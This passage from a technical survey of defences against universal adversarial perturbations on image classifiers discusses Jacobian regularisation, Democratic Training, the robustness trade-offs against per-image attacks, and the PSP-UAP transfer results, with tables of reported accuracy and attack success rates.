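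‖J_N v‖₂² = Σ ‖J_i v‖₂² ≤ ( Σ ‖J_i‖_F² ) ‖v‖₂²

The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J, which equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. It is therefore at least as large as the largest singular value, which gives the inequality. Reducing the Frobenius norms therefore limits how much a single perturbation can change the scores of all the images together.

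Co and colleagues state the bound for any q-norm of the output, but it can fail for q below 2. For example, a Jacobian whose only column is (1, 1) has a Frobenius norm of 1.41, but a step of length 1 changes the output by 2 in the l1 norm.

The derivation also contains a minor error. It expands ‖J_N‖_F² as a sum of inner products ⟨J_i, J_j⟩ over all pairs of images, where the inner product multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds the results. Because J_N stacks the Jacobians vertically, only the terms with i = j should appear. The final bound, ‖J_N‖_F ≤ Σ‖J_i‖_F, is still true, but ‖J_N‖_F does not depend on how well the Jacobians are aligned.

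Alignment matters because it determines how close one perturbation can come to the bound. If each Jacobian has a single row of length g, a unit vector can reach the bound of Ng² when all N rows are parallel, but cannot exceed g² when they are perpendicular. Co and colleagues measure alignment by the cosine similarity of two Jacobians:

sim(x_i, x_j) = ⟨J_i, J_j⟩ / (‖J_i‖_F ‖J_j‖_F)

A similarity of 1 means that one Jacobian is a positive multiple of the other, so a small perturbation changes the scores of both images in the same proportions. The similarities would be the entries of NᵀN, which are the cosines between boundary normals, if each Jacobian consisted only of the gradient of the score gap and the network were linear between each image and its boundary.

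With several rows, the measure can miss shared directions. Suppose the first pixel raises only the score of class A for one image and only the score of class B for another, and no other pixel affects any score. The similarity is zero because the nonzero entries are in different rows, even though both images are sensitive to the same pixel.

During training, Co and colleagues add (λ/2) times the average of ‖J_i‖_F² to the loss. The table shows results for a LeNet with λ = 0.05 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of clothing. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the l-infinity budget is 0.2 for MNIST and 0.15 for Fashion-MNIST, or about 51 and 38 on the 0 to 255 scale. The last column gives the average share of images that a targeted perturbation moves to its target class.

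| Dataset | Training | Errors, clean images | Errors, untargeted attack | Moved to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.9% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| | Universal adversarial | 1.8% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| | Jacobian penalty | 0.9% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 9.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% |
| | Universal adversarial | 16.7% | 34.1% | 26.6% |
| | Jacobian penalty | 9.2% | 30.0% | 30.6% |

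The penalty does better than universal adversarial training in three of the four comparisons under attack without measurably reducing clean accuracy, although larger penalties did reduce it. On MNIST, attacks with budgets of 0.25 and above regained some success.

The penalty also lowered the median similarity between Jacobians, measured over a million pairs of test images, from 0.58 to 0.18 on MNIST and from 0.46 to 0.11 on Fashion-MNIST. This agrees with the slower fall of the singular values after adversarial training on MNIST. It doesn't show whether the lower similarity or the smaller size of the Jacobians protects the network, because the penalty causes both.

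A small Jacobian does not by itself guarantee robustness, because rescaling all the class scores changes the Jacobian's size but not the predicted labels. The ordinary part of the training loss limits this rescaling because it penalises correct answers given with low confidence. But a full account would have to compare the Jacobian with the gap between the top two scores, which the bound omits.

An earlier paper, *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018), applies the penalty in a second phase after ordinary training and reports that combining it with adversarial training increases robustness further. Co, Martinez-Rego and colleagues followed up with *Jacobian ensembles improve robustness trade-offs to adversarial attacks* (2022), which combines the penalty with ensembles of networks and reports a better balance of accuracy and robustness than earlier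 methods.

### Democratic Training

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, propose a repair for finished networks that needs neither universal perturbations nor a change of architecture. It relies on the entropy of a hidden layer. They convert the layer's outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, using the softmax function, and compute

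H = −Σ p_k log p_k

The entropy is high when many units respond about equally and low when a few dominate. With four units, outputs of (0, 0, 0, 0) give an entropy of 1.39, while (3, 0, 0, 0) gives 0.53.

Sun and colleagues found that targeted universal perturbations hardly changed the entropy in early layers but lowered it sharply in deep layers. In the deep layers, the entropy for perturbed images was close to the entropy for the perturbation alone. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' view that universal perturbations are features.

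The repair uses at most 5% of the training images:

1. Starting from a clean image, take several gradient steps that lower the entropy of a deep layer, keeping the total change within an l-infinity budget.
2. Compute the network's loss on the altered image and on the clean one, with the correct label for both.
3. Adjust the weights to lower a weighted average of the two losses.

Each image is perturbed individually, so this is a kind of adversarial training in which the attack targets a layer's entropy instead of the classification loss. "Democratic" refers to the aim of making the network rely on many features.

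Across seven networks, the repair cut the average success rate of targeted universal perturbations from 79.4% to 2.8%. Accuracy on perturbed images rose from 12.6% to 69.3%, clean accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points, and the repair took 19 minutes on average. These figures overstate the defence because the perturbations were computed for the original networks. When Sun and colleagues computed new ones for six repaired networks, the success rate averaged 23.6%, ranging from 5.8% to 40.9%, down from an average of 81.3% for the same networks before the repair.

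Sun and colleagues also tried an attack that keeps the entropy from falling, and its success rate on a repaired ResNet-50 stayed at or below 0.1%. But they again appear to have computed the perturbations on the original network, so the test doesn't show what an attacker who had the repaired weights could do. Untargeted perturbations were harder to stop. Repair lowered their average fooling rate from 90.7% to 30.0%, but the rate for VGG-19 was still 55.9%. On VGG-19, they found no clear difference in entropy between clean images and images with untargeted perturbations, which may explain the weaker result.

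The next table compares Democratic Training with other defences, averaged over six networks.

| Defence | Accuracy on perturbed images | Targeted success rate | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Training | 66.5% | 2.6% | −2 points |
| Fine-tuning on targeted individual attacks | 46.4% | 16.7% | −10 points |
| Fine-tuning on untargeted individual attacks | 29.5% | 45.5% | −17 points |
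| Fine-tuning on ten universal perturbations | 47.6% | 22.3% | 0 points |
| TRADES | 81.6% | 2.2% | −11 points |

TRADES resists the attack at least as well but reduces clean accuracy much more. The two kinds of fine-tuning on individual attacks used the same small set of images and the same number of gradient steps as Democratic Training, so their poor results are weak evidence about full adversarial training.

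### Protection against individual attacks

Defences aimed at universal perturbations mostly keep more clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, but they leave many images open to individual attacks. In Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, PGD training and universal adversarial training both kept accuracy above 86% under a universal perturbation. Under individual attacks, accuracy was only 17.2% after universal adversarial training, compared with 45.8% after PGD training. A variant of universal adversarial training that updated the perturbation with the Adam optimiser reached 91.6% accuracy under universal perturbations but only 2.6% under individual attacks.

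Adversarial training with a single gradient step protects poorly against both universal and individual perturbations, so the strength of the training attack matters too. PGD training takes about four times as much computation as universal adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues knew of no ImageNet network that could withstand individual perturbations with an l-infinity norm of 10, which is a strong practical reason to defend only against universal ones.

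Mummadi and colleagues found the same trade-off on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in which a network labels every pixel. They trained two networks to nearly the same accuracy on clean images, then searched for the smallest perturbation that made each network output a chosen false scene.

| Training | Universal perturbation | Individual perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9 | about 3 |
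| Adversarial | 62.5 | 11 |
| Shared adversarial | 111.7 | 5.9 |

They suggest that an individual perturbation can both add patterns from the false scene and erase edges of the real one, whereas a universal perturbation can only add patterns because the attacker does not know the image. Shared training therefore teaches the network to ignore added patterns but protects the image's existing details less. The norms are upper limits from particular attacks on a few images, but the differences are large.

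A network trained against universal perturbations can also help an attacker. Shafahi and colleagues computed PGD perturbations for individual images on one CIFAR-10 network and applied them to four others. Perturbations from the universally trained network reduced the others' average accuracy to 35.4%, compared with 74.9% for perturbations from an ordinary network.

There is less evidence on how the other two defences handle individual attacks. In 2021, Co and colleagues tested the Jacobian penalty only against universal perturbations, although the 2018 work on the penalty reports better robustness to individual ones. Sun and colleagues leave extending Democratic Training to other kinds of attack for future work.

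### Recent attacks on adversarially trained networks

Lee and colleagues tested PSP-UAP, their 2025 data-free method, on two ImageNet networks trained with ensemble adversarial training, which uses perturbations computed on several other networks. They computed the universal perturbation on an ordinary ResNet-152, with an l-infinity budget of 10. It fooled the adversarially trained Inception-v3 on 19.8% of images and Inception-ResNet-v2 on 13.1%. The older TRM-UAP reached 17.0% and 11.5%.

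For comparison, a PSP-UAP perturbation made on ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary Inception-v3 on 42.3% of images. The 13.1% rate is not much higher than the 8% to 12% that Tsuzuku and Sato measured for random noise on four other networks.

These are transfer attacks, so they show that these two networks are not very sensitive to the directions that affect an ordinary ResNet-152. The robust networks could still be sensitive to other directions shared across inputs, which an attacker with access to their weights might find.

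Compressing the perturbed images as JPEG files, which discards fine detail, gave less protection. The PSP-UAP perturbation made on ResNet-152 fooled that network on 85.7% of uncompressed images and 58.6% of compressed ones. On VGG-16, the rate fell only from 88.6% to 73.6%.
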